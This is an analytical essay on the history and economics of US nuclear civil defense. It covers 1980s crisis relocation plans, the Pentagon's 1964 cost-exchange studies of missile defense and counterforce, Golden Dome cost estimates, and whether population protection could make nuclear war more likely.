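By June 1982, 39 local governments had rejected key elements of the civil defense program, mostly relocation. They were few nationally, but they included New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston. In two of the four regions that GAO visited, state planners kept writing plans despite local opposition. In 1984, Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis issued an executive order barring state spending on relocation for nuclear war and declaring that such a war could be prevented but not survived.

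### Would people have had time to leave?

Relocation would work only if the attack came neither too early nor too late. The Center for Defense Information argued that more people could die in an attack during the evacuation than if everyone had stayed home, since people on the road would have no shelter. Planners replied that a surprise attack was very unlikely and that most people would leave quickly. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that 60 to 70 percent of people in risk areas could leave within a day and more than 95 percent within three, though New York would take three and a half days.

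By the planners' own figures, evacuating was a good gamble if war was coming anyway. Even if only 20 percent of people survived an attack that caught them on the road, the same share as with no civil defense, evacuating would save more people on average than staying, unless the chance of being caught was above about 73 percent. If the evacuation were only half as effective, that threshold would fall to about 57 percent.

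This calculation assumes a war, but an evacuation might have helped to start it. Nehnevajsa thought a president might refuse to order an evacuation because it could make a probable war inevitable. FEMA's main answer was that the United States would be responding to a Soviet evacuation.

Traffic was the objection most people could picture. A prototype plan for New York divided residents by ZIP code, license plate and birth date. Some would leave at once for the George Washington Bridge, while their neighbors waited twelve hours and took the Lincoln Tunnel. In Washington, drivers with odd-numbered plates were to wait until those with even-numbered plates had left. Time's *Dig a Hole* (1982) described this as contrary to human nature. FEMA answered that in past evacuations, in peace and war, people had overwhelmingly obeyed the law and helped one another.

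Real evacuations support FEMA's view that people would not panic, but not its view that officials could control the evacuation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people. About 144,000 people living within 15 miles left, roughly two-fifths of that area's population. Sullivan and colleagues had assumed that only 10 percent would leave a threatened city without orders. People would probably not have followed a departure schedule based on license plates.

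In September 2005, more than two million people left the Houston area within a few days as Hurricane Rita approached. Most got away before the storm arrived, but many spent 20 hours or more in traffic, and some ran out of fuel. About 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. At a similar rate, moving 116 million people would kill roughly 5,000. That is far fewer than the tens of millions whom relocation was supposed to save, but in a false alarm the evacuation would cause those deaths without saving anyone.

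Evacuees might also go home too soon. Britain moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of its cities in the first days of September 1939. When no bombs fell, around half returned by January. An American evacuation would have been harder to sustain, because most of the cities' workers would have left too. Early results from a government study suggested that even if people returned without an attack, the economic damage could last one to three years. Soviet leaders could have waited for the Americans to go home, if their own people could stay out of the cities longer.

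### Could evacuees have survived in the host areas?

The Soviet Union could also have aimed at the host areas. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that this would kill about 35 million more people. The death toll depended heavily on how widely the evacuees had spread out. If they gathered in towns, an attacker who had already used 6,000 one-megaton weapons on missile silos and cities could destroy every town of more than 5,000 people with about 2,000 more. If they spread evenly across the country's farmland in shelters rated at 10 psi, more than 80 percent of the population would survive the blast from even 14,000 such weapons.

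The plans FEMA was writing resembled the first case more than the second. Schools, churches, kitchens, water mains and the officials that a large group of evacuees would need are all in towns. The best protection against retargeting would therefore have made it much harder to feed and care for people.

Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against nuclear weapons, declared, "There is no effective civil defense." It argued that blast, heat and radiation would kill people even in shelters, and that fallout would reach evacuees. *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), a book edited for the group by the physician Jennifer Leaning and the urban planner Langley Keyes, criticized the whole plan to relocate people from cities. *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"*, an article in the magazine *Dissent*, exaggerated in claiming that virtually all scientists and doctors had dismissed the idea.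 Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, had co-written a study in 1976 on how a relocated population could survive.

The doctors' argument about fallout was weak, because planners expected fallout in the host areas and earth-covered shelters would have blocked most of it. The doctors' doubts about medical care were better founded. Sullivan and colleagues assumed that nobody with radiation sickness would receive treatment, but they considered epidemics, caused by shortages of food, water and medical supplies, the most serious later danger. They did not count those deaths because they thought "proper planning" would keep the number small. GAO found that this planning had not happened. There were no enhanced plans for supplying the host areas, and the old shelter stocks had deteriorated until they were of little use.

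The program's defenders sometimes weakened the case for it further. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a reporter that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and three feet of dirt. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said. The field tests partly supported his claim about the shelter, but no official study predicted that everyone would survive.

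### How the program ended

FEMA began to change the program while GAO was still reviewing it. Starting in fiscal year 1984, state planners were to help communities write evacuation plans for every hazard they faced, including hurricanes, chemical spills, nuclear power accidents and nuclear attack. The chairmen of two House subcommittees thought FEMA had changed little except the names.

In May 1984, the House voted 301 to 87 against eliminating money for defense against nuclear attack, according to the Heritage Foundation. The administration made the decisive cut a few months later. The White House ordered FEMA to "terminate the buildup in civil defense" and allowed the agency less than half of the $284 million it had requested, according to United Feature Syndicate's *Civil defense falls to budget ax* (1985). That returned spending to roughly its level before Reagan announced the seven-year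 plan.

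## Could an attacker cancel missile defense and counterforce more cheaply than they were built?

The Pentagon estimated in 1964 that the Soviet Union could usually cancel American missile defense and counterforce for less than they cost to build. Offsetting one more Soviet missile with defenses around American cities would cost three to twenty times as much as the missile, depending on how much of the country the government wanted to save. Destroying Soviet missiles before launch was far cheaper at first, but the Soviet Union could raise the cost by spreading its missiles out or moving them to sea. The case for both therefore depended on whether the United States could keep paying longer than the Soviet Union.

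### How the 1964 studies worked

Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led the January and September studies for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research. Brown had first told him to join a group examining 18 nuclear issues. As Kent recalled in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), he left because the group had no method for comparing the issues, and Brown told him to study damage limitation himself.

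Kent's method was to spend on each means of limiting damage until a further dollar would save the same number of people whichever means it went to. Every means has diminishing returns. The first interceptors, for example, protect New York, and later ones protect much smaller cities. Suppose another billion dollars would save two million people if spent on missile defense and three million if spent on counterforce. The planner should then move money from missile defense to counterforce until the two gains are equal. Kent's team plotted survivors against spending for each means and measured the slopes of the curves with a ruler.

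Departing somewhat from the best split made little difference. In one September example, the United States could spend $6.4 billion on hunting submarines and $8.8 billion on attacking missile silos, or $10 billion and $5.4 billion respectively. About the same Soviet payload would get through either way, for almost the same total cost.

Kent also let the attacker adapt to every defense. In the January study, the Department of Defense analysts assumed that Soviet planners knew where all the defenses were and could attack them or go around them. A $15.1 billion program would have paid for full fallout shelters and for defenses around 15 target areas. If Soviet planners attacked the most valuable cities first, defended or not, those defenses could save up to 22 percent of the population. Attacking undefended cities instead could cut that gain by as much as 14 percentage points.

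An attacker could also send bombers instead of missiles, so the analysts put anti-aircraft batteries wherever they put missile defenses. The batteries added only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the missile defense, which would have been nearly worthless against a mixed attack without them.

### Defending the cities

Nike-X, the Army's planned missile defense, would have used large radars to direct interceptors at warheads nearing their targets. The January analysts priced the radar and buildings for one defended area at $400 million and each interceptor at $1.25 million. They gave each interceptor an 80 percent chance of destroying the object it was fired at.

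Each Soviet missile aimed at a defended city would release about ten objects. Firing one interceptor at each object would cost $12.5 million in total, half the price of a reliable Soviet missile. But the Soviet Union could aim its next missile at any city, so the United States would have to station interceptors in advance at every city it wanted to save.

The analysts calculated how much more the United States would have to spend on city defenses, after building full fallout shelters, to keep the same share of industry intact if the Soviet Union added one reliable missile. The ratios in this table are that cost divided by the missile's price of $25 million.

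| Industry surviving | People surviving | Cost to offset one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | $80 million | 3.2 |
| 60% | 69% | $140 million | 5.6 |
| 70% | 75% | $260 million | 10.4 |
| 80% | 82% | $500 million | 20 |

The first row is somewhat too pessimistic, because the analysts designed the defenses for a 400-missile attack and did not redesign them for larger ones. Even so, the ratio gets worse quickly as the government tries to save more.

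Fallout shelters did much better on the same test. The January study shows how many reliable missiles the Soviet Union would need to aim at cities to kill half the population under each program. Pricing the additional missiles at $25 million each gives a cost-exchange ratio for each step.

| Step | Added US cost | Extra Soviet missiles needed | Cost of those missiles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
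| Full fallout shelters | $5.8 billion | 350 | $8.8 billion | 0.7 |
| Defenses for 15 target areas | $9.3 billion | 170 | $4.3 billion | 2.2 |
| Defenses for 30 | $8.1 billion | 150 | $3.8 billion | 2.2 |
| Defenses for 60 | $12.7 billion | 60 | $1.5 billion | 8.5 |

Fallout shelters were the only measure that cost less than the missiles needed to cancel it, at least if the Soviet Union kept exploding its weapons at ground level. Kent's teams made shelters the first purchase in both studies.

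### Destroying missiles before launch

City defenses alone were so expensive that the January analysts looked at reducing the attack at its source. They gave a reliable Minuteman warhead a 60 percent chance of destroying the missile site it was aimed at. A second warhead helps only if the first one failed, so it adds 60 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 24 percentage points. A third adds 9.6 points. In general, if one warhead has a probability p of destroying the site, the nth warhead adds:

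p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The Soviet Union was then placing its protected missiles in groups of three, close enough for one warhead to destroy all three. A reliable Minuteman cost $12 million over five years. This table shows what each successive warhead would cost per working Soviet missile destroyed, based on the study's prices and counting 80 percent of Soviet missiles as reliable.

| Warhead | Added chance of destroying the site | Cost per missile, three at a site | Cost per missile, one at a site |
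|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $8 million | $25 million |
| Second | 24% | $21 million | $63 million |
| Third | 9.6% | $52 million | $156 million |
| Fourth | 3.8% | $130 million | $391 million |

The first warhead aimed at a Soviet missile site destroyed missiles for a third of what the Soviet Union had paid for them, and for a tenth or less of what it would cost to offset them with city defenses. A government trying to preserve 70 percent of industry would find even a fourth warhead worthwhile against a three-missile site, because city defenses would cost $260 million per missile.

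Adding counterforce therefore sharply lowered the cost-exchange ratio. Once the United States had paid to deal with the 250 missiles it could not target, it could offset each further dollar of Soviet spending with about 90 cents. This held whether it wanted to save 50, 60 or 70 percent of its industry.

The Soviet Union could undo much of this by putting each missile at its own site. For each dollar the Soviets added, the United States would then have to spend $1.80 to have 50 percent of its industry survive, $2 for 60 percent and $3 for 70 percent. In November 1965, McNamara reported in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, a Department of Defense draft memorandum to President Johnson, that the Soviets were building single silos. He expected them to have 500 to 800 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but by then they had well over a thousand.

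Dispersal would also cost the Soviet Union money, however. Large missiles carry payload more cheaply than small ones, but they put more of it at risk in each silo. The September analysts for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering calculated that, to keep a million pounds of payload after an American attack, the Soviets would need to spend $6 billion if the United States spent $2 billion on counterforce, and $18 billion if it spent $10 billion. They would need to spend more because they would have to buy more and smaller missiles. An extra $8 billion of American spending would thus require an extra $12 billion of Soviet spending, so counterforce against missiles in fixed silos could cost less than offsetting it.

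Kent had to defend his arithmetic about the second warhead within his own service, the Air Force. One general wanted the Pentagon to plan on two warheads for every Soviet silo, and insisted that each had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Kent replied that if the first warhead was that effective, the second would add only nine percentage points to the chance of destroying the silo. A second warhead adds the most when the first has an even chance of failing. The general complained to Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, who opened a meeting by announcing that he meant to demote Kent to colonel. By Kent's account, LeMay then saw the flaw in the general's argument and dropped the matter.

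### Empty silos and submarines

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, set the planning figure for counterforce at zero warheads per silo. He reasoned that the United States would not strike first, so the Soviets would have launched most of their missiles before American warheads landed.

Kent's team answered that one warhead per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos still held missiles, and Enthoven and Brown accepted this. According to the September study, if the goal was for half the population to survive, counterforce made sense only when at least 72 percent of the silos were full. The threshold fell to 26 percent for 70 percent survival and to 12 percent for 80 percent survival, because the alternative, saving those additional people with Nike-X, was so expensive. These figures are for missiles with 4,000 pounds of payload, and the thresholds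 were lower for larger missiles.

Missiles at sea were a harder problem. The January analysts compared a Soviet force with 100 missiles that the United States could not target, mostly because they were on submarines or in unknown places, with a force that had 250. The cost of saving 60 percent of American industry was $11 billion against the smaller number and $27 billion against the larger. At $20 million each, the 150 additional missiles would have cost the Soviet Union $3 billion, so the United States would have had to spend more than five dollars to offset each Soviet dollar.

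The September study added hunting Soviet missile submarines as a sixth means of limiting damage. Navy planners proposed to follow them with ships, aircraft, attack submarines and listening devices on the seabed. They estimated that about $14 billion could neutralize most of a fleet of 50 to 100, but only if the submarines stayed fairly crude. If the Soviet Union extended the range of its submarines' missiles from 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles, the cost would rise by a quarter. Another improvement would multiply it by two to four. Censors removed the description of that improvement, but it was almost certainly quieter running. The Soviet Union later made both improvements.

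### What saving 70 percent would have cost

In the September study's main case, the Soviet Union spent $37 billion on attacking forces: $12 billion on land-based missiles, $16 billion on missile submarines and $9 billion on bombers. Kent gave $28 billion as the lowest cost of a defense that would leave 70 percent of Americans alive, divided as follows:

- $12.8 billion for missile defense
- about $6 billion for missiles to attack Soviet bases and silos
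- $5.2 billion for fallout shelters
- about $3 billion for bomber defense
- about $1 billion for hunting submarines

A table in the study gives a total of $31.4 billion. With either total, the United States would spend less than the Soviet Union. The published cost-exchange ratio was 0.8 for 70 percent survival and 1.7 for 90 percent.

These figures look much better than the January figures for city defenses alone, but they need two large qualifications. They assume that American warheads arrive while every Soviet land-based missile is still in its silo. If the Soviet Union fired everything at American cities first, the share of the population surviving would fall by about 14 percentage points. In the main case, it would fall from 70 percent to about 56 percent, and deaths would rise from 63 million to about 92 million. The United States could regain part of that loss by designing its defenses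 for a Soviet first strike, but they would then do worse in a war where American warheads caught the missiles in their silos.

The published ratios are also averages over each side's whole budget, but what matters in an arms race is the ratio for additional spending. Suppose the Soviet Union already had the $37 billion force and spent another $12 billion on land-based missiles. By the study's figures, the United States would have to spend another $16 billion to keep 70 percent of its people alive, or another $25.4 billion to keep 85 percent alive. The marginal ratio was therefore 1.3 at 70 percent survival and 2.1 at 85 percent. This supports Kent's statement that creating damage was always cheaper, at the margin, than limiting it, at least if the Soviet Union spent the money on the right weapons.

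Kent remembered the true ratios as much worse, about 2 to 1 for 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 for 90 percent. He wrote that the published figures used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, and that the charts he showed McNamara used corrected Soviet costs.

There are reasons to doubt this. The September analysts stated that they had priced Soviet weapons in dollars, as if American manufacturers had built them, so no exchange rate should have been needed. A correction to Soviet prices would also have multiplied both ratios by the same amount, but one of Kent's ratios is 2.5 times the study's and the other is 3.5 times. Kent was writing more than forty years later and had lost many of the graphs. The study contains ratios of 2.0 and 5.9, but those are for the Soviet Union defending 60 and 80 percent of its own people against American forces. Kent may have confused the two sets,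 or he may have shown McNamara charts that differed from the published ones. The marginal ratios of 1.3 and 2.1 are safer to rely on.

### What McNamara concluded

By Kent's account, McNamara looked at the charts and decided that the United States would probably lose this race and should stay out of it. He thought it would be hard to defend a strategy that would leave more than 60 million dead even if it succeeded. He proposed instead to negotiate a treaty with the Soviet Union restricting nationwide defenses, which could lead to limits on offensive weapons.

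The September analysts had been more hopeful. They wrote that the United States could maintain "a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost, while keeping its ability to destroy the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union spent $10 billion to create damage and the United States spent the same amount to limit it, 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet second strike.

McNamara and the analysts read the same figures differently because the analysts asked what the United States could achieve at a given ratio of spending, while McNamara asked whether the Soviet Union would spend more to change that ratio. An unfavorable ratio did not by itself mean that the United States would lose. The Soviet economy was perhaps half as large as the American one, so if the United States had spent twice as much as the Soviet Union, each country would have given up a similar share of its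 income. The analysts warned that their ratios did not measure the strain on the two economies. McNamara's conclusion therefore depended on his judgment that Soviet leaders would spend as much as they needed to keep American cities at risk.

McNamara gave Johnson that judgment in writing in November 1965. He said the Soviet Union had the technical and economic capacity to keep American deaths from falling below "some tens of millions", and that in a first strike it could do so for substantially less than the United States would pay for the additional defenses. This is better evidence of his thinking than Kent's memoir because McNamara wrote it at the time.

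The same draft contradicts another of Kent's recollections. Kent wrote that the annual presidential memorandum of 1963 included guidance on limiting damage, and that in 1964 this guidance was "quietly absent". But McNamara counted part of the nuclear force toward damage limitation in his memorandum of December 1964. In the 1965 draft he called damage limitation one of two basic capabilities the country should have, and reminded Johnson that he had said so the year before.

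Kent's account of the money was more accurate. In the 1965 draft, McNamara rejected the Army's plan to deploy Nike-X in full, which would have cost $15.7 billion to build and $861 million a year to operate. He also rejected a new interceptor aircraft that would have cost about $4.4 billion. He kept about $400 million for further development of Nike-X and $184 million for civil defense, mostly to continue the existing program. Damage limitation remained a goal, but McNamara would not fund most of the weapons that could have achieved it against the Soviet Union.

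The military kept pressing for missile defense. The Army had asked for $188.2 million to prepare Nike-X for production, according to a November memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965). In December 1966, missile defense was still one of five major issues on which McNamara and the chiefs disagreed (*Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas*, 1966).

In 1965 McNamara thought that a light missile defense, costing $5 billion to $8 billion to build and run, would have a good chance of preventing any substantial damage from the few missiles China might have in the 1970s. In September 1967 he announced such a system, called Sentinel. In 1969 President Nixon redirected it toward protecting missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. The Army finished one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

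### How the United States answered Soviet defenses

American planners also had to plan an attack against a possible missile defense, and their response is a useful test of Kent's assumption that an attacker will adapt. In the 1960s, American intelligence watched the Soviets build what looked like a missile defense complex near Tallinn, in Estonia. Planners at Strategic Air Command assigned 200 warheads to destroy it, five for each of 40 sites.

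Analysts in McNamara's office called this allocation "ridiculous", and the Air Force asked Kent to check it. He assumed that each site had 15 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If the United States launched 1,000 warheads and ignored the defenses, 520 would reach their targets. If it aimed the first 200 at the sites, 694 of the remaining 800 would get through. The planners had been about right, given their assumptions.

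But the assumptions were wrong. The complex turned out to be a defense against aircraft, and McNamara had told Johnson in 1965 that it might not be a missile defense. The United States had therefore committed 200 warheads against a missile defense that did not exist. Cautious attackers can overreact and commit more resources to overcoming a defense than its actual performance would justify.

The longer-lasting American answer was to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target. The September analysts thought this would let the United States cancel every $10 million of Soviet missile defense for about $7 million. They assumed Soviet interceptors would cost $2 million for each object they shot down. Five small warheads would fit in a thousand pounds of payload, which would cost about $7 million to put on a new submarine missile and $10 million to stop.

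In his fiscal 1968 budget recommendations, McNamara asked for $3.2 billion over five years to deploy Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with multiple warheads. He also planned to put multiple warheads on 400 Minuteman III missiles.

### Did accuracy change the arithmetic?

Multiple warheads made missile defense harder but counterforce against silos easier. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile per silo, while a missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos, including ones that hold multiple-warhead missiles.

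Accuracy matters more than explosive power. The September analysts used this formula for the chance that a silo survives one warhead, where L is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and CEP is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land:

chance of survival = 0.5^(L² / CEP²)

A warhead with a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo leaves it a 40 percent chance of survival. Halving the CEP raises that 40 percent to the fourth power (0.4⁴), which is less than 3 percent. Without better accuracy, an attacker would need eight times the yield to get the same result, because L grows only with the cube root of the yield. The analysts expected the technology of the mid-1970s to give warheads a 90 percent chance of destroying even a hardened silo. They left large missiles with multiple warheads out of their calculations, partly because such missiles would be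 tempting targets.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that greater accuracy had since transformed the balance. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. At those rates, if the United States fired two warheads at each of an enemy's 200 silos, about 166 missiles would survive an attack with the 1985 weapon and about eight would survive one with the 2017 weapon. Lieber and Press also argued that better satellites, drones and data processing were making mobile missiles harder to hide.

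Eight missiles could still destroy eight cities, or more if each carried several warheads. The calculation also makes two assumptions that are the weak part of the case for counterforce: that the enemy won't launch its missiles while the warheads are in flight, and that all those missiles are in silos. The Soviet Union deployed truck-mounted intercontinental missiles from 1985, partly because American warheads threatened its silos.

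In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), political scientist Charles Glaser and physicist Steve Fetter judged that China could preserve its ability to retaliate even if the United States tried hard to eliminate it. China could build more mobile missiles and better submarines, and use decoys and jamming against the satellites and aircraft searching for them. The United States might destroy much of China's nuclear force in a surprise attack, but it could not count on destroying enough to prevent retaliation.

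China's behavior since then fits their argument better. It has built more than 300 new silos in its northern deserts, and the Pentagon estimates that its stockpile has grown from the low hundreds of warheads to more than 600. China may have had several motives, and the expansion has been expensive. But the silos recreate Enthoven's problem in another form, because an attacker that did not know which ones held missiles would have to aim at all of them. In late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100.

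Lieber and Press are right that silos no longer protect missiles as they did in 1964. Whether counterforce could limit damage to a few cities depends mainly on whether the attacker can find missiles that move, and it would not know how many it had failed to find until after it had started the war.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a missile defense for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had built a small system of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop an attack by a country such as North Korea. Trump's order also covered attacks by Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles in their first few minutes of flight, before they release warheads and decoys.

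Kent's team examined a version of this idea, called BAMBI, in September 1964. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are near the enemy's launch sites at any moment. The team estimated that the United States would need 270 satellites to keep ten within range of the Soviet missile fields, at a cost of $5 billion over five years. If each satellite carried three interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the system could destroy about 18 missiles launched at once.

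That is nearly $280 million for each missile destroyed, while a medium-sized Soviet missile cost about $17 million by the study's cost formula. The defense would do better against launches spread over a longer time, because fresh satellites would replace the spent ones about every 13 minutes, but the Soviet Union would choose the timing. The analysts left BAMBI out of their recommended defenses because they doubted its technology and thought it suited few circumstances.

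Launching satellites has become far cheaper since then, but at any given time most orbiting interceptors would still be too far away to stop a missile. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten modern North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 for each missile. Even at a remarkably low $1 million to build and launch each interceptor, offsetting one more missile in such a salvo would cost $1.6 billion, and an intercontinental missile costs a small fraction of that.

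Estimates of Golden Dome's price vary so widely because they describe different systems:

- In May 2025, Trump said that it would cost $175 billion and be working within about three years.
- That same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.
- In September 2025, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute put the 20-year cost at between $252 billion for a limited system and $3.6 trillion for one meant to withstand a large attack by Russia or China.
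- In March 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, raised the official figure to $185 billion.

The official cost figure is close to the low end of the independent estimates, which would pay for a defense against a small attack. That defense would not keep Russia or China from adding missiles.

Supporters can reply that even a leaky defense would save lives, and that an attacker could not be sure which of its warheads would get through. In 1991, Kent calculated that 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would save 14 percent of the value of the targets in an attack by 1,000 warheads on 1,000 targets. If the attacker gave up 20 warheads to carry 400 light decoys, the defense would save about 11 percent. But if the defender's radars could tell which warheads were heading for the most valuable targets, and the attacker had no good decoys, the same interceptors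 would save 32 percent. Better sensors could therefore more than double the value of a defense without adding interceptors, which would give an attacker a strong reason to build better decoys.

Missile defense might still work against a small arsenal. The 44 existing interceptors have succeeded in a little over half of their tests. If that rate held in war and one failure did not make another more likely, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, and the system could engage eleven warheads. That might be enough against North Korea as long as it has few long-range missiles and poor decoys. In 1965, McNamara likewise thought a light defense against China was feasible but a full defense against the Soviet Union was not. China now has hundreds of missiles, too many for a defense of that size to stop.

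## Would protecting the population have made war more likely?

Shelters that saved tens of millions of people in a war could still have led to more deaths overall if building them made war more likely. In the Pentagon's main example of January 1964, full fallout shelters would have lowered expected deaths unless they raised the chance of war by more than about 46 percent in relative terms. Nobody could measure such an effect. But the Soviet Union ran a far larger civil defense program than the United States for two decades, and its record suggests that shelters built in peacetime had little effect on the risk of war. Evacuating cities during a crisis might have had a much larger effect.

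### How protection could lead to war

A threat to retaliate deters leaders only if they dread the retaliation, so a country that could survive it might be harder to deter. Its leaders might plan an attack, strike first in a crisis because they feared the enemy was about to, or take more risks because they expected the other side to give way.

A deliberate attack makes sense only to leaders who think their own losses would be tolerable. Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1966 that American defenses could not make losses tolerable. He questioned the value of cutting American casualties from 120 million to 60 million, and said that even missile defense, shelters and interceptor aircraft together would leave nuclear war "an unacceptable course of action for us" (quoted by Army officer Joshua Kiser in *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence*, 1986). Brown was arguing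 against buying the defenses, but his reasoning also implies that they would not have tempted an American president to attack.

A frightened leader might strike first even while expecting terrible losses. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, analysts at RAND, described the choice in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959). Soviet leaders might have to weigh ten million dead from American retaliation against 150 million dead if the United States struck first. If they cared only about their own country's deaths, and were sure of retaliation, they would do better to strike first whenever

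q > R / A

where q is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, R is the deaths from retaliation, and A is the deaths from the enemy's first strike. With these numbers, a 7 percent chance of an American attack would be enough. If retaliation would kill 100 million people, the chance would have to exceed 67 percent. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the United States had to be able to kill many times ten million people in retaliation.

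Civil defense lowers both R and A, but it probably lowers R by a larger share. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the government, testified in 1976 that shelters could be fairly effective against weak attacks and much less so against heavy ones (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War*, 1976). Retaliation is the weaker attack because it comes from a force that has already been damaged. Suppose shelters cut a country's deaths from retaliation (R) from 40 million to 15 million, and its deaths from an enemy first strike (A) from 100 million to 70 million. Its leaders would then do better to strike first if the chance of an enemy attack were above about 21 percent, rather than 40 percent. The other side can calculate this too, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike before it comes.

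Brown described this danger to Soviet scholars in a 1975 speech. He said that if both countries deployed extensive missile defenses, advisers could more easily persuade a leader in a crisis that striking first, with some luck, would be less disastrous than waiting. He thought the advisers would still be wrong.

Evacuation could prompt an attack, because a government that sees its enemy's cities emptying may want to strike before the people are safe. The physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner wanted the United States to prepare for evacuation, but they conceded in *Civil defense in limited war* (1976), a debate with the physicist Sidney Drell, that evacuating during a crisis would "greatly aggravate the situation."

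Leaders might also take more risks because they trusted protection that did not work. Critics often called civil defense both useless and dangerous, and both could be true. Kahn told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that a government would back down if it believed its opponent was confident, "whether or not their confidence is justified." A leader who overrated his shelters could bring on a war in which the shelters would save few of his people.

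### The case that protection would prevent war

Supporters of civil defense expected it to make some wars less likely. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Soviet leaders might doubt that promise if keeping it would kill most Americans. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn reported asking Americans how many deaths at home they would accept to keep the promise. After some discussion, most gave figures between 10 million and 60 million.

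By that standard, fallout shelters would have done little to support the promise if the Soviet Union responded by attacking cities, since about 100 million Americans would still have died in the Pentagon's main example. Shelters would have helped more if the Soviet Union attacked only military targets, cutting deaths from 63 million, just above Kahn's range, to 21 million.

A president whose people could survive retaliation could more believably threaten to use nuclear weapons first. Kahn wanted protection to have this effect, which Panofsky feared. The threat might stop Soviet leaders from invading Europe, or it might frighten them into attacking the United States before the president acted. Whether protection makes war more or less likely therefore depends partly on whether war is more likely to start with an invasion or with a first strike made out of fear.

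Kahn accepted that protection might weaken deterrence in some situations. In 1976 he said he was willing to make a surprise attack on cities slightly less unthinkable to protect people in other kinds of war. He recalled that in polls around 1960, nearly all strategists had called such an attack the least likely way for a war to start, though they spent about 90 percent of their effort studying it. He favored a cheap program with better evacuation plans, costing perhaps $300 million to $400 million a year, compared with the roughly $80 million the government was then spending.

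Other supporters worried about blackmail. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate SALT I, warned that the Soviet Union could attack American missiles and then hold the unprotected American population hostage to prevent retaliation. Wigner imagined Soviet leaders evacuating their cities and making demands like Hitler's on Czechoslovakia in 1938. He argued that they would never make such a threat if Americans could also evacuate or take shelter.

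In the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), Brian Green argued that civil defense on one side was destabilizing, because the protected side might think it could attack and survive, but that similar programs on both sides would make war less likely. Matching programs would answer Wigner's fear of blackmail, since neither side could threaten the other from greater safety, but they would not remove the pressure to strike first. If both countries had the shelters in the example above, striking first would become the better choice for each government at a 21 percent chance of attack, down from 40 percent.

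Green replied that Soviet planners wanted to destroy American weapons, not civilians, and so had no reason to rush an attack before Americans reached shelter. This is a good answer to the idea that they would hurry to kill evacuees, but a weaker one if they took the evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to launch its missiles. They would then have had a reason to rush, to destroy the missiles before launch.

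### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit?

In the Pentagon's 400-missile example, full fallout shelters cut deaths from 70 percent of the population to 48 percent. If p is the chance of war without shelters and p′ the chance with them, expected deaths are equal when

p′ / p = 0.70 / 0.48 ≈ 1.46

A rise from 10 percent to 14.6 percent, for example, would cancel the benefit. This table gives the same calculation for other cases from the Pentagon's 1964 studies and the 1978 study of crisis relocation.

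| Measure and attack | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | Increase in the chance of war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters, main 1964 example | 70% | 48% | 46% |
| Fallout shelters, attack on cities only | 53% | 33% | 61% |
| Fallout shelters, attack on military targets only | 30% | 10% | 200% |
| Relocation, if the attacker targets evacuees | 62% | 29% | 114% |
| Relocation, if the attacker ignores evacuees | 62% | 13% | 377% |

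These percentages are relative to the original risk, so the margins of safety are smaller than they look. If the chance of war over some period was 1 percent, an increase of less than half a percentage point, too small for any intelligence agency to detect, would cancel the benefit of shelters in the main example.

The threshold also depends on what the full shelter program is compared with. Just marking and stocking existing spaces would have cut deaths to 62 percent. Building the rest of the shelters would then have been worthwhile only if it raised the chance of war by less than about 29 percent.

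The threshold also depends on whose deaths count. If American retaliation would kill 80 million Soviet citizens with or without American shelters, counting those deaths would lower the threshold in the main example from 46 percent to about 25 percent. For someone who, like Nixon, measured the loss by whether the nation survived, the threshold would be zero.

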